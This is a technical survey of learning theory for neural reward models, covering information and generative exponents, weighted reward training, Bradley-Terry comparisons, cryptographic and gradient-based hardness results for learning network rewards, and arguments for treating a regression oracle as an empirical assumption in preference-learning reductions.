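Hermite polynomials measure the strength of this push. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. If G is a standard Gaussian number, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials of G averages to zero. The i-th Hermite coefficient of g is the average of g(G)·He_i(G), and the information exponent of g is the smallest i ≥ 1 with a nonzero coefficient. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives an exponent of 1 for a straight line or a ReLU and 2 for a square or an absolute value.

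For g = He₃, the first coefficient is the average of G⁴ − 3G². The averages of G², G⁴ and G⁶ are 1, 3 and 15, so this coefficient is 3 − 3 = 0. The second is zero because He₃·He₂ is odd. The third is 15 − 18 + 9 = 6, so the information exponent is 3.

A component of degree k in the reward correlates with the unit's output in proportion to m^k, so the gradient that raises m is proportional to m^(k−1). For He₃ and an overlap of 0.03, that factor is only 0.001. A rough calculation turns this into a training time:

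- A step of size η raises m by about η·m^(k−1) on average.
- The step also has a random part of length about η√d. Rescaling w to length 1 afterwards shrinks m by about η²·d·m.
- The gain exceeds the loss if η is below m^(k−2)/d, which is d^(−k/2) at the start.
- At that step size, for k above 2, the overlap needs about d^(k−1) steps to reach a constant size. For k = 2, it needs about d steps and a logarithmic factor.

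With d = 1,000, learning He₃ would take about a million steps. This is a real limit of plain SGD, since *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a matching lower bound for it on bounded single-index targets.

### How transforming the labels helps

The learner can change the information exponent by first transforming the labels. Squaring He₃ makes the second Hermite coefficient 36, which lowers the exponent to 2. Cubing He₃ makes the first coefficient 324, which lowers the exponent to 1. The generative exponent, p, is the lowest information exponent that any label transformation can give, so for He₃ it is 1.

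*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced the generative exponent and showed that it is at most 2 for every polynomial, and equals 2 only for even ones. Other smooth functions can be harder to learn, such as the link z²·e^(−z²), which has generative exponent 4.

Gradient training can transform labels without a hand-designed transformation. Lee and colleagues showed that when SGD takes a second step on the same examples, the gradient contains a nonlinear function of each label, because the first step moved the weights by an amount that depends on the label. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the He₃ target. With fresh examples at every step, the units failed to align with the hidden direction even after on the order of d² examples. With repeated steps on one batch, the network reached low test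 error from roughly d examples. Their theorem, for a modified SGD that trains the layers one after the other, gives a time and sample size of order d^max(p−1, 1).

### A reward network trained on weighted scores

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, apply this theory to reward models. When the objective penalizes movement away from a reference policy, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and the temperature β sets how strongly the policy favors high rewards. One extra unit of reward makes an answer 7.4 times as likely relative to the others at β = 0.5, and 55 times as likely at β = 0.25. Accuracy matters most on the answers this policy is likely to give, so Higuchi and colleagues weight each training example by e^(y/β), where y is its observed score.

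Their network has one hidden layer. In the first stage, the last layer stays at its random starting values and online SGD trains each hidden unit on a fresh example per step:

w ← w + η·a·y·e^(y/β₁)·ψ′(w·x)·x⊥, then rescale w to length 1.

Here a is the unit's last-layer weight, ψ is the activation function, x⊥ is the part of x at right angles to w, and β₁ is the temperature for this stage. The update keeps the part of the gradient that involves the label and drops the part that involves the network's current output, an approximation suited to small last-layer weights.

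The weighting also transforms the labels, because

y·e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

contains every power of y. Consider the reward −He₄(z) = −z⁴ + 6z² − 3, which peaks at 6 when z is ±1.73. Its information exponent is 4, so unweighted online SGD would need about d³ steps, or a billion for d = 1,000. The function is even, so its generative exponent is 2. The y² term supplies a second Hermite coefficient of about 192/β₁ when β₁ is large, and the time falls to about d steps, multiplied by β₁².

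The general theorem states that a constant fraction of the hidden units reach a substantial overlap with θ* after a number of steps of order

β₁^(2(I−1)) · d^max(p−1, 1),

where I is the lowest power of the reward that brings the information exponent down to p. The temperature must exceed a threshold that does not depend on d. Below it, the weights could concentrate training on a few misleading examples with high scores. If β₁ is very high, the weights become nearly equal and most of the benefit disappears.

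If we ignore constants, logarithms and the temperature factor, recovery at d = 1,000 takes 1,000 steps for p = 2 and a million for p = 3. Higuchi and colleagues study rewards that are polynomials bounded above. Damian and colleagues' bound on the exponent rules out p = 3 for any polynomial, so recovery takes about d steps for all of these rewards. He₃ is not one of them because it has no upper bound. Raising the overlap to 1 − ε takes about d/ε² further steps, or 100,000 for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

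### From features to a policy

In the second stage, the hidden units stay fixed and weighted ridge regression fits the last layer to T₂ new examples. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, so this fitting problem is convex. The fitted reward r̂ then defines a policy that multiplies reference probabilities by e^(r̂/β₂), where the temperature β₂ can be lower than β₁.

Higuchi and colleagues compare the true average reward of this policy with that of an ideal policy built from the true reward at a chosen temperature. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the gap is at most of order

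A + M·D·[β₂^(−(α+3)/2)·(1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1−(α+1)/4)·(T₂δ)^(−1/4)].

The term A covers both any difference between the two temperatures and the error from confining the learned policy to a bounded region of inputs. M is the largest magnitude of the reward in that region, N is the number of hidden units, and D measures how well the weighted training data cover the inputs most likely under the policies. The constant α is 1/2 if the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, and smaller if the peak is flatter.

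The bound improves slowly with data, since halving the sampling term takes sixteen times as many examples. It also requires much more data for greedier policies. With α = 1/2, halving β₂ multiplies the sampling term by 2.6, and offsetting that takes about 45 times as many examples even if D stays the same.

The bound does not show that adding hidden units closes the gap. The radius of the bounded region must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions the units span. If N units point in independent directions, the radius is at least of order √N, and a reward of degree four can reach size N² inside the region. M then grows faster than 1/N shrinks.

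These figures are for weights computed from observed scores, which Higuchi and colleagues regard as the idealized case. In a version closer to practice, the weights come from a frozen proxy reward, and the harm from a low temperature depends on the number of dimensions the units span. With ten dimensions, halving β₂ multiplies the approximation term by 64 and the sampling term by 11, again with D held fixed. An imperfect proxy can concentrate the weights on a small region where its scores are high, which leaves little effective data elsewhere.

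### From scores to comparisons

The theorem explains how a reward network can discover a feature, but it falls far short of providing an oracle that a preference-learning reduction could call. It assumes that labels are noisy numerical scores, while the reductions receive comparisons. It also assumes that inputs are independent and Gaussian. The layers train in separate phases on a weighted loss, while engineers usually train all layers together on an unweighted log loss. The theorem evaluates only one final policy and gives no regret bound on arbitrary sequences.

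Replacing scores with comparisons removes the mechanism that made the weighting useful. Every function of a two-valued label is a linear function of it, so no nonlinear transformation can help, and the information and generative exponents are equal. Damian and colleagues show that these exponents can also be high, giving an example of a yes-or-no label whose exponent is 4. They also prove that no processing of a label, random or otherwise, can reduce the generative exponent, so switching to comparisons never makes a problem easier by this measure.

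Comparisons do, however, bend the reward before the learner sees it. Suppose the reward is c·He₃ for a small constant c, and two independent Gaussian inputs compete under the Bradley-Terry model. If Δ is the difference of their rewards, the first wins with probability

σ(Δ) ≈ 1/2 + Δ/4 − Δ³/48.

The cubic term has a first Hermite coefficient of −324c³/48, or −6.75c³, in the first input's hidden feature, while the term Δ/4 has none, so the exponent falls from 3 to 1 without any weighting. The same correlation drives the hidden units early in training on log loss, while the network's scores are near zero. For −He₄, the same expansion lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. Ordinary comparisons may therefore suffice for the first stage of training, though the signal is weak when rewards are small, and the calculation does not cover later stages.

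Recent theory on comparisons mostly addresses other parts of the problem. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies a deep reward network fitted to pairwise comparisons, but defines the fitted network as the optimizer of an objective, not as the output of a training algorithm. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and lets an unknown increasing function turn reward differences into win probabilities. Kallus also calls this a single-index model, but the index is the whole difference in rewards, which may be a complicated function of the input. The consistency theorem for the likelihood version also assumes an oracle, because it requires an exact maximizer.

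In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyze gradient training with direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward network. In a simplified model of alignment, they show that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient signal and improve the optimization landscape. They study which responses to sample, not whether training recovers a hidden feature.

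### Several directions and other inputs

Real preferences probably depend on more than one feature, such as accuracy and tone. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn polynomial targets that depend on a fixed number of hidden directions. For inputs of dimension d, the network needs d examples and d² time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d.

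Early in training, each hidden unit behaves like a vector multiplied repeatedly by the same matrix. The hidden directions have large eigenvalues and sampling noise has small ones, so repetition suppresses the noise. It also suppresses every hidden direction except the strongest. Suppose two hidden directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and the noise has 0.5. After ten multiplications, the weaker direction has fallen to 11% of its original size relative to the stronger one, while the noise has fallen to 0.9% of its original size relative to the weaker direction. After fifty, the weaker direction has almost vanished. In the proof, training of the first layer therefore stops at an intermediate time, when the units together still span every hidden direction.

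This result allows several loss functions, but it still requires Gaussian inputs and separate training of the layers, and it assumes noiseless labels. It also excludes targets in which some directions become visible only after the network has learned others. Zhang and colleagues describe concurrent work that uses standard gradient descent and proves partial recovery of some directions, but not all. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) reports that rigorous results for general multi-index models are scarce because the difficulty depends on how the link function couples the directions.

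Recent work has relaxed the Gaussian assumption somewhat. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) studies multi-index models whose inputs have independent coordinates with mean zero and variance one, and *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) refers to results for inputs whose distribution is unchanged by rotation. The internal features of a language model are unlikely to satisfy either condition, because they are correlated and vary much more in some directions than in others.

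### Data that the learner's choices produce

The independence assumption is harder to drop, because a learner that favors high rewards changes the distribution of its own inputs. With the reward −He₄, a good policy concentrates on inputs whose hidden feature is near ±1.73. The feature is then no longer Gaussian, so products of different Hermite polynomials no longer average to zero, and the exponents stop predicting the training time.

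*Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) proves a regret bound in such a setting. The learner's action is any vector of length 1, and its average reward is f(θ*·action), where f is a known increasing function. In each round, the learner acts near its current estimate of θ*, adding a random component at right angles to the estimate to explore. It then observes a noisy numerical reward and takes one SGD step.

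For f(z) = z³, regret is at most of order d³ + d√T. With d = 20 and T = 1 million rounds, this is 28,000, or 0.028 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. The d³ term, 8,000, is the regret from finding a roughly correct direction. Any method that fixes its actions in advance would incur regret of at least order d⁴, or 160,000, so collecting data adaptively helps here. In simulations of this case with d = 20, SGD found the hidden direction despite the nonconvex loss.

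The result depends on the link function f being increasing. Rajaraman and Han construct a reward that first falls and then rises as the overlap grows. On this reward, SGD with a poor start, small steps and little exploration stays below an overlap of 0.2 with high probability. With independent Gaussian inputs, the theory does not need f to be increasing.

They also point out that an online regression oracle's guarantee would not be enough to obtain the best regret in this problem, so they analyze the path of SGD directly. This is consistent with the dueling reduction, whose regret bound grows with the number of actions and gives no guarantee when the actions form a continuous sphere. For large action sets, then, proving that a network meets the oracle assumption may be less useful than proving how it learns from the actions it selects.

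## The case that no efficient method can be the oracle for general networks

The positive theorems all restrict the reward, either to functions of small kernel norm or to functions of a few hidden directions with well-behaved inputs. Some such restriction is necessary if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, because then no polynomial-time algorithm, gradient-based or not, can accurately predict preferences for every reward that a small neural network can compute.

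### Why comparisons are no easier than labels

Suppose a system compares every new answer with one fixed reference answer. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the reference answer's reward to zero. If x describes the question and the new answer, and f(x) is the new answer's reward, the new answer wins with probability σ(f(x)). Each comparison is a noisy yes-or-no label for x, and the reward network's log loss is the logistic loss for that label. Learning rewards from a class of networks therefore includes logistic regression over that class as a special case.

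Large rewards almost eliminate the noise. If a network g outputs 1 or −1, the reward 20·g(x) makes the better option lose about twice in a billion comparisons. A million comparisons would then almost certainly contain no wrong label, so the learner's task would be ordinary classification.

If regression from exact, noise-free labels is hard for some class of bounded networks, learning preferences is hard for that class too. Someone who has examples (x, f(x)), with f between 0 and 1, can turn each one into a comparison by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability σ(f(x)). If a preference learner then returns accurate win probabilities, applying the inverse of σ to them recovers f. The slope of σ between 0 and 1 is at least 0.1966, so the squared error in f is at most 26 times the squared error in the probability.

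An online regression oracle would provide such a learner. The learner runs the oracle on T independent examples and averages its T successive predictors. Under realizability, the average predictor's expected squared distance from the truth is at most Reg(T)/T. If Reg(T) is at most √T times a polynomial in the network's size, this bound falls below any fixed level after polynomially many rounds.

The obstacle is computation time rather than the amount of data needed. Networks with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^32,000 functions, so the weighted vote for finite classes would have regret of order 22,000. But the vote requires updating up to 2^32,000 numbers after every comparison.

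### Exact training

The oldest hardness results concern exact fitting. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and a threshold output can correctly classify a given set of labeled binary inputs. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-complete problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that training ReLU networks is ∃ℝ-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP.

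An exact maximum-likelihood oracle would solve Blum and Rivest's problem. Suppose the reward is 10 where the threshold network outputs yes and −10 where it outputs no, and 1,000 labels are turned into comparisons with the reference. A network that classifies every example correctly has a total log loss of about 0.05, while one that makes even a single mistake has a loss of at least 10. The best network's loss therefore shows whether any network classifies every example correctly.

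This result concerns proper learning, in which the output must belong to the given class. Zhao warns that it does not automatically extend to improper learning, in which any accurate predictor will do. The dueling reduction uses only the oracle's predictions, so an improper oracle suffices. Rohatgi and Foster (2025) add in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* that learning from independent examples that fit the class can be substantially easier than optimizing over arbitrary datasets. NP-hardness is thus evidence against an efficient oracle that computes exact maximum likelihood on every dataset, but it leaves open whether an efficient regression oracle exists.

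Closing that gap takes stronger assumptions. Daniely and Vardi (2021) explain in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that it is very difficult to reduce NP-hard problems to improper learning, because the learner may output any predictor. All the lower bounds they know of for improper learning rest on cryptographic assumptions or on assumptions about the hardness of random problems.

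### Secrets in the weights

Daniely and Vardi start from a pseudorandom generator that stretches a secret string of n random bits into a much longer string. Each output bit depends on only a constant number of secret bits, whose positions are chosen at random. The positions and the rule that combines the bits are public. They assume that, for a suitable rule, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell the long string from truly random bits.

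The generator can be turned into preferences by having each new answer encode one list of positions and having the user prefer that answer to the reference if the corresponding output bit is 1. A small network with the secret in its weights computes this preference exactly. If a learner trained on some of the comparisons could predict the rest with 90% accuracy, it would get about 900 of 1,000 held-out comparisons right. It would get only about 500 right, give or take 16, if the bits were coin flips, so its score would distinguish the generator from chance. The argument uses only the learner's predictions, so it covers improper learning.

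Daniely and Vardi show in this way that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn on binary inputs with an arbitrary distribution, even if the number of hidden units grows arbitrarily slowly with n. Under a stronger conjecture about one particular generator, learning a network with a constant number q of hidden units requires time of order n^(q/21), which is n¹⁰ for 210 units. For Gaussian inputs, their result requires three layers of ReLU units, including the output unit.

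Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) reduced this to two hidden layers in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. They assume that learning with rounding is hard. In that problem, each example contains a random vector and its inner product with a secret vector, computed modulo an integer q and then rounded. To obtain Gaussian inputs, they give each bit a random magnitude and encode its value in the sign. A ReLU network cannot compute a sign exactly near zero, so they design the network's output to be zero where a sign would be unreliable.

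They also prove that, for networks above a certain constant depth, learning stays hard even if the learner may request the exact value of f at any input. The proof assumes that one of two standard cryptographic problems is hard. One of them, learning with errors, is to find a secret vector from inner products that contain small random errors. The result applies to duels because a learner with exact values could simulate any duel by looking up both rewards and tossing a suitably biased coin. So being able to choose which answers to compare does not, in general, make network rewards efficiently learnable.

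Even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn if the labels contain a little noise. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise, assuming that a continuous version of learning with errors is hard. The result holds for noise that shrinks at any polynomial rate in the input dimension, so the noise can be too small to noticeably affect the random draws that turn labels into comparisons.

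*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) strengthens the foundations by proving that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from noiseless labels on inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid. The proof assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points) in the worst case. Any efficient learner, classical or quantum, that brought the squared error down to 0.01 for every such network would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for those problems. A constant prediction has a squared error of about 0.083. On the preference scale from −1 to 1, an oracle would need an average squared error of about 0.0015 to reach Qian's threshold, compared with 0.018 for the best constant prediction.

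Qian's result is asymptotic, and its parameters are enormous. Even for an eight-dimensional lattice, where the lattice problems are easy, the construction needs a network with more than 10¹⁶⁵ inputs. Like the width theorem for deep ReLU networks, the result settles only a question of principle.

Without realizability, even a single threshold unit is hard to learn. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows this for Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels. If learning with errors is hard, no efficient algorithm can find a linear classifier through the origin that is nearly as accurate as the best one. This is compatible with the convexity of log loss for linear rewards, because when the labels don't fit the model, the weights with the lowest log loss may make many more classification errors than the best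 linear classifier.

### Why a gradient says little about a parity

Gradient methods have a separate weakness with parity functions. Suppose a vector x of n bits, each 1 or −1, describes an answer, and the user prefers it to the reference when the product of the bits in a hidden subset S is 1. This product, χ_S(x), is the parity of the bits in S. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 units can compute it exactly, according to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025).

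Let y be 1 if the new answer wins and −1 if it loses. The log loss is then

log(2·cosh(f/2)) − y·f/2,

and only the last term contains the label. The average gradient for a weight θ_j therefore depends on S only through a multiple of

c_S = average over x of χ_S(x)·g(x), where g = ∂f/∂θ_j.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The 2^n parities form an orthonormal basis for functions of n bits, so the squares of c_S over all subsets S add up to the average of g². If |g| never exceeds 1, the root-mean-square of c_S is at most 2^(−n/2).

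For n = 100, this is about 10⁻¹⁵, and a batch would need about 10³⁰ random comparisons to estimate an average that accurately. The gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the target, so it gives practically no guidance unless the network's weights happen to line up with S.

The argument extends to all statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through averages that are accurate to within a set tolerance. Gradient descent on the average loss is one such algorithm if its gradients have limited precision.

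Without noise, Gaussian elimination can find S from little more than n examples, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2. Moderate rewards make the problem harder than large ones because they produce more noise. With rewards of 1 and −1, the better option loses 27% of comparisons, and the resulting wrong equations make elimination fail. Cryptographers assume that learning parities with noise is intractable, and Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) use a variant of that assumption in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*. If it holds at this noise level, no efficient algorithm, proper or improper, can learn Bradley-Terry preferences for all one-hidden-layer networks with n + 1 units, even with uniformly random binary inputs.

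The usual statistical-query bound shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity. Shoshani and Shamir prove a stronger result for ordinary one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian initial weights. For every sufficiently large fixed parity, gradient descent with added Gaussian noise makes exponentially little progress unless the number of steps is exponential in |S|. They use the linear loss −y·f, whose gradient is proportional to that of the log loss while the scores are near zero.

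### The same obstacle with Gaussian inputs

In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) built a family of networks that behave like parities on Gaussian inputs. Each network uses k of the n coordinates and has one hidden unit for each of the 2^k patterns of signs on those coordinates. Each unit's output weight is the product of the signs in its pattern. Flipping the sign of any chosen coordinate flips the sign of the network's output, so networks that use different sets of coordinates are uncorrelated. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, each network has 1,024 hidden units, and the family contains about 2.6 × 10²³ networks.

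The theorem for classification covers labels of 1 and −1 whose mean is an odd, increasing function of the network's output f. Comparisons with a zero-reward reference have this form because their mean is tanh(f/2). For m hidden units, a statistical-query algorithm needs at least n^(Ω(log m)) queries or a correspondingly fine tolerance to predict noticeably better than chance. If m is polynomial in n, this query count grows faster than any polynomial in n. The bound requires no unproved assumption and holds for any predictor the algorithm outputs, including very wide networks. It is compatible with the wide-network guarantee because these targets lie outside every comparator ball of polynomial radius.

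The experiments of Goel and colleagues closely resemble reward modeling. In one, the target had 128 tanh units and 14 inputs, and the labels were noisy wins and losses of the kind described above. A network with 640 hidden units, trained by gradient descent on 6,000 examples, reached almost zero training error, but its test error stayed high. Its low training loss therefore did not show that it had learned the preferences.

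The signs of the output weights are crucial, and half of them are negative in these networks. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, proves that one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with positive output weights and no biases are learnable in polynomial time, even with noisy labels. In a reward network of this kind, features can only raise the reward. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues had listed the learnability of these positive networks as an open problem in 2022.

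Zheng's algorithm uses high-order moments of the data instead of gradient descent. Its sharpest guarantee requires the mean label to equal the network's output. A comparison label has mean tanh(f/2), which is close to f/2 only for small rewards. A second guarantee allows a mismatch, but its error bound multiplies the squared mismatch by a factor of order k³, up to logarithms, where k is now the number of hidden units.

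| Result | Network | Inputs and labels | Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest | Two hidden threshold units | Arbitrary binary data | P ≠ NP | Efficient exact fitting (proper) |
| Goel and colleagues | One hidden layer | Gaussian inputs, noisy yes-or-no labels | None | Efficient statistical-query methods, proper or improper |
| Daniely and Vardi | One hidden layer; three ReLU layers for Gaussian inputs | Binary or Gaussian inputs, no noise | Local pseudorandom generators exist | All efficient learners, proper or improper |
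| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Gaussian inputs, no noise | Learning with rounding is hard | All efficient learners, proper or improper |
| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | One hidden layer | Gaussian inputs, slight noise | Continuous learning with errors is hard | All efficient learners, proper or improper |
| Huang and Juba | One threshold unit | Gaussian inputs, arbitrary labels | Learning with errors is hard | Efficiently finding a near-best linear classifier |
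| Qian | Two hidden layers | Uniform grid inputs, no noise | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | All efficient learners, including quantum and improper ones |

### What small batches change

The gradient bounds depend on noise or limited precision in the gradient. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, make the dependence explicit. If gradient descent adds noise of size s to gradients computed on batches of m examples, its error rate on a randomly chosen target is at least

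1/2 − (J/s)·(1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here J is the total length of the gradients when the labels are random, and C measures how well one target predicts another. For parities on n bits, C is 2^(−n), which is negligible for large n. If J/s is 10, a batch of 100 million examples gives a lower bound of 0.4, which is close to guessing. With a batch of 10,000, the bound is negative, so it rules nothing out.

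They also prove that this gap is real by showing that SGD with one example per step can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, if the network has a suitable architecture and starting weights. The starting weights, which do not depend on the target function, encode a program that the SGD updates carry out. Such a network can learn noiseless parities by imitating Gaussian elimination, even with some noise in the gradients. Goel and colleagues note that an unconditional lower bound for SGD would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

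This construction limits the gradient argument, but the argument still applies to ordinary reward networks. Developers do not start from weights that encode Gaussian elimination, and Shoshani and Shamir's theorem covers a standard random start. The construction also does not get around the cryptographic results. SGD can imitate any efficient learner, but if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient learner exists for these classes.

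Hardness can also coexist with a loss that has no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications. These networks can compute parities, yet whenever the network can represent the target, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for its function is a global minimum.

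The difficulty comes from saddle points, where the slope is zero but some path still leads downhill. For a parity of n bits, one saddle is flat up to an order of at least n/2. With 40 bits, moving the weights by 0.1 from that saddle would change the loss by only about 10⁻²⁰, ignoring constants. So a proof that a network has no bad local minima would not show that gradient descent trains it efficiently.

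### Are human preferences a hard instance?

ReLU networks can represent parities, yet they learn many practical tasks well. Furman and colleagues conclude that practical targets must have some property that worst-case targets lack. Golowich and colleagues agree that supervised learning is often easy in practice, but add that nobody has stated precisely which structure in natural data makes it easy.

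One can easily invent preferences that are as hard to learn as the theorems require. For example, users might approve a message only if it carries a valid authentication code made with a secret key. Cryptographers design such codes so that nobody can predict them from examples. Ratings of helpfulness or tone don't depend on a comparable secret, and people with similar tastes can often predict one another's choices.

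Pretraining further weakens the analogy between learning parities and learning preferences. The parity argument averages over targets chosen independently of the starting weights, so a typical target has almost no correlation with any feature the network already computes. A pretrained language model has learned from text in which people praise, correct and complain, so its features may correlate strongly with what users prefer. If they do, the gradient carries a usable signal from the first step. The hardness theorems don't show how strong that correlation is for a given dataset, or whether it extends to every detail that users care about.

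If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve small prediction error for every reward network of a given polynomial size, even when the true reward belongs to the class. A preference-learning theorem that lets F contain all such networks remains true, but no efficient subroutine satisfies its oracle assumption for the whole class. Training may still succeed on a particular dataset from a particular starting network.

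## The case for treating the oracle as an empirical assumption

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can learn every reward that a small network can compute. Researchers who design reductions reply that developers never need to learn every such reward. Supervised learning usually works on natural data, though theory does not yet explain why. Designers should therefore assume that it works and prove the rest of the guarantee from that assumption.

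Golowich and colleagues compare this approach to cryptography, where researchers study what follows from an assumption before anyone knows whether it is true. They want hardness results to reflect the difficulties practitioners meet. A proof that a task is hard only because prediction is hard is of little use to practitioners, since deep networks already predict well in areas from speech recognition to protein folding. Rohatgi and Foster call the belief that gradient descent finds good minimizers the "basic ansatz" of supervised learning, a working assumption justified by its results. They also acknowledge that access to an oracle is "fundamentally an assumption."

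Treating the oracle as an empirical assumption predates deep learning. In *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues (2005) note that learners often predict well, although nobody can prove without assumptions that they will. They propose proving a relative statement instead, that if the oracle does well on the problems the reduction creates, the whole algorithm does well on the original problem.

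The hardness theorems don't rule out this defense, because it can rely on a weaker condition. The proof for the dueling algorithm MinMaxDB applies the oracle's bound only to the sequence the run produces. A developer therefore needs to assume only that one pretrained network will stay close to the truth on one stream of questions. The developer still has to guess the bound in advance, because the tuning constant γ depends on it.

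Boosting, which combines many crude classifiers into an accurate one, is a successful precedent. Its guarantee assumes that the crude learner beats chance on every reweighted dataset the algorithm constructs, even though the reweighting emphasizes examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning Reductions that Really Work* that this assumption could fail, but that boosting has been extremely effective in practice.

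### How accurate predictions become good decisions

The simplest learning reduction turns a choice among k labels into k yes-or-no questions. One predictor per label learns whether that label is correct, and the system picks a label that gets a yes. If the predictors have an average error rate of ε, the final choice has an error rate of at most (k − 1)·ε. With ten labels and an average error rate of 2%, the bound is 18%.

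This guarantee becomes useless when the labels are noisy. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most accurate answer to each yes-or-no question is then no, so the system has to guess at random and is wrong two thirds of the time. Always choosing the first label would be wrong only 60% of the time.

Regression solves this problem by having each predictor estimate the probability of its label. The system then picks the label with the highest estimate. If r is the average squared difference between the estimates and the true probabilities, the final choice loses at most √(2kr) in accuracy.

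Suppose two of ten labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the rest have zero. The smallest squared error that can cause a wrong choice occurs when the predictors estimate 0.5 for both. This gives two squared errors of 0.01, or an average of 0.002 over the ten predictors. The bound is √(2·10·0.002) = 0.2, which equals the accuracy lost by picking the less likely label. The square root in Saha and Krishnamurthy's dueling bound has a similar origin, because a small prediction error can cause a larger decision error.

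Beygelzimer and colleagues tested both versions in 2015 with linear predictors on images of handwritten digits, and regression gave better results. They plotted the loss on the created subproblems against the error on the original task. Such a test is directly relevant to the oracle assumption because it measures both the guarantee's premise and its conclusion.

### What the assumption buys

One benefit is modularity. Foster and Rakhlin point out that a user of SquareCB can choose the oracle "to be whatever works best," so a developer can replace a linear model with a neural network without designing a new way to explore. The algorithm needs essentially no memory beyond the oracle's own. Progress on one kind of oracle can also help with many tasks. The blog Machine Learning (Theory) lists several reductions to binary classification in which an error rate of e on the binary problems leads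 to a proportional loss on the original task. For multiclass classification, for example, the final error is at most 4e.

In practice, however, a reduction may suit one learner much better than another. In 2005, Beygelzimer and colleagues tested two versions of a reduction for problems in which different mistakes have different costs. The version covered by their proof trains a single classifier on all pairs of labels together, while the other trains a separate classifier for each pair. On a dataset about types of glass, with decision trees as the oracle, the single-classifier version had an average cost of 722 and the separate-classifier version 157. With boosted naive Bayes, the single-classifier version did better, at 245 compared with 363. They suggest that the single-classifier version is less stable because its training examples are not independent draws from one distribution.

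The assumption also separates regret from the oracle's errors from regret from exploration. These are the first and second terms of MinMaxDB's regret bound, γ·Reg(T)/4 + 5KT/γ. In the earlier example of ten answers, a million rounds and an excess loss of 100, the best γ is about 1,414, and each term is about 35,000. A better network that reduced the excess loss to 25 would cut the first term to about 8,800 and leave the second unchanged. If the developer then retuned γ, the bound would fall from about 71,000 to about 35,000. A developer can use the two terms to see whether a better network or a better exploration rule would help more.

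Finally, a developer can partly monitor the condition while the system runs. After each duel, the system can compare the oracle's prediction with the result and update the total loss. The developer cannot calculate the regret from this total alone, because that also requires the loss of the best function in the class, which is harder to obtain. Still, partial monitoring gives regression oracles an advantage over exact maximum-likelihood oracles, because a developer usually cannot check whether a large network has reached the global minimum of its training loss.

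### From classifiers to neural networks

Researchers have long run reductions with oracles weaker than those in the theorems. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) assumes an oracle that finds the best classifier when different mistakes have different costs. The algorithm calls this oracle only about √(KT/log N) times in T rounds, where K is the number of actions and N is the number of candidate decision rules. The experiment, however, used an online variant. Foster and Rakhlin note that this variant has no guarantee and that the classification problem is intractable even for simple classes. This was one reason for the move to regression oracles, which can use gradient methods.

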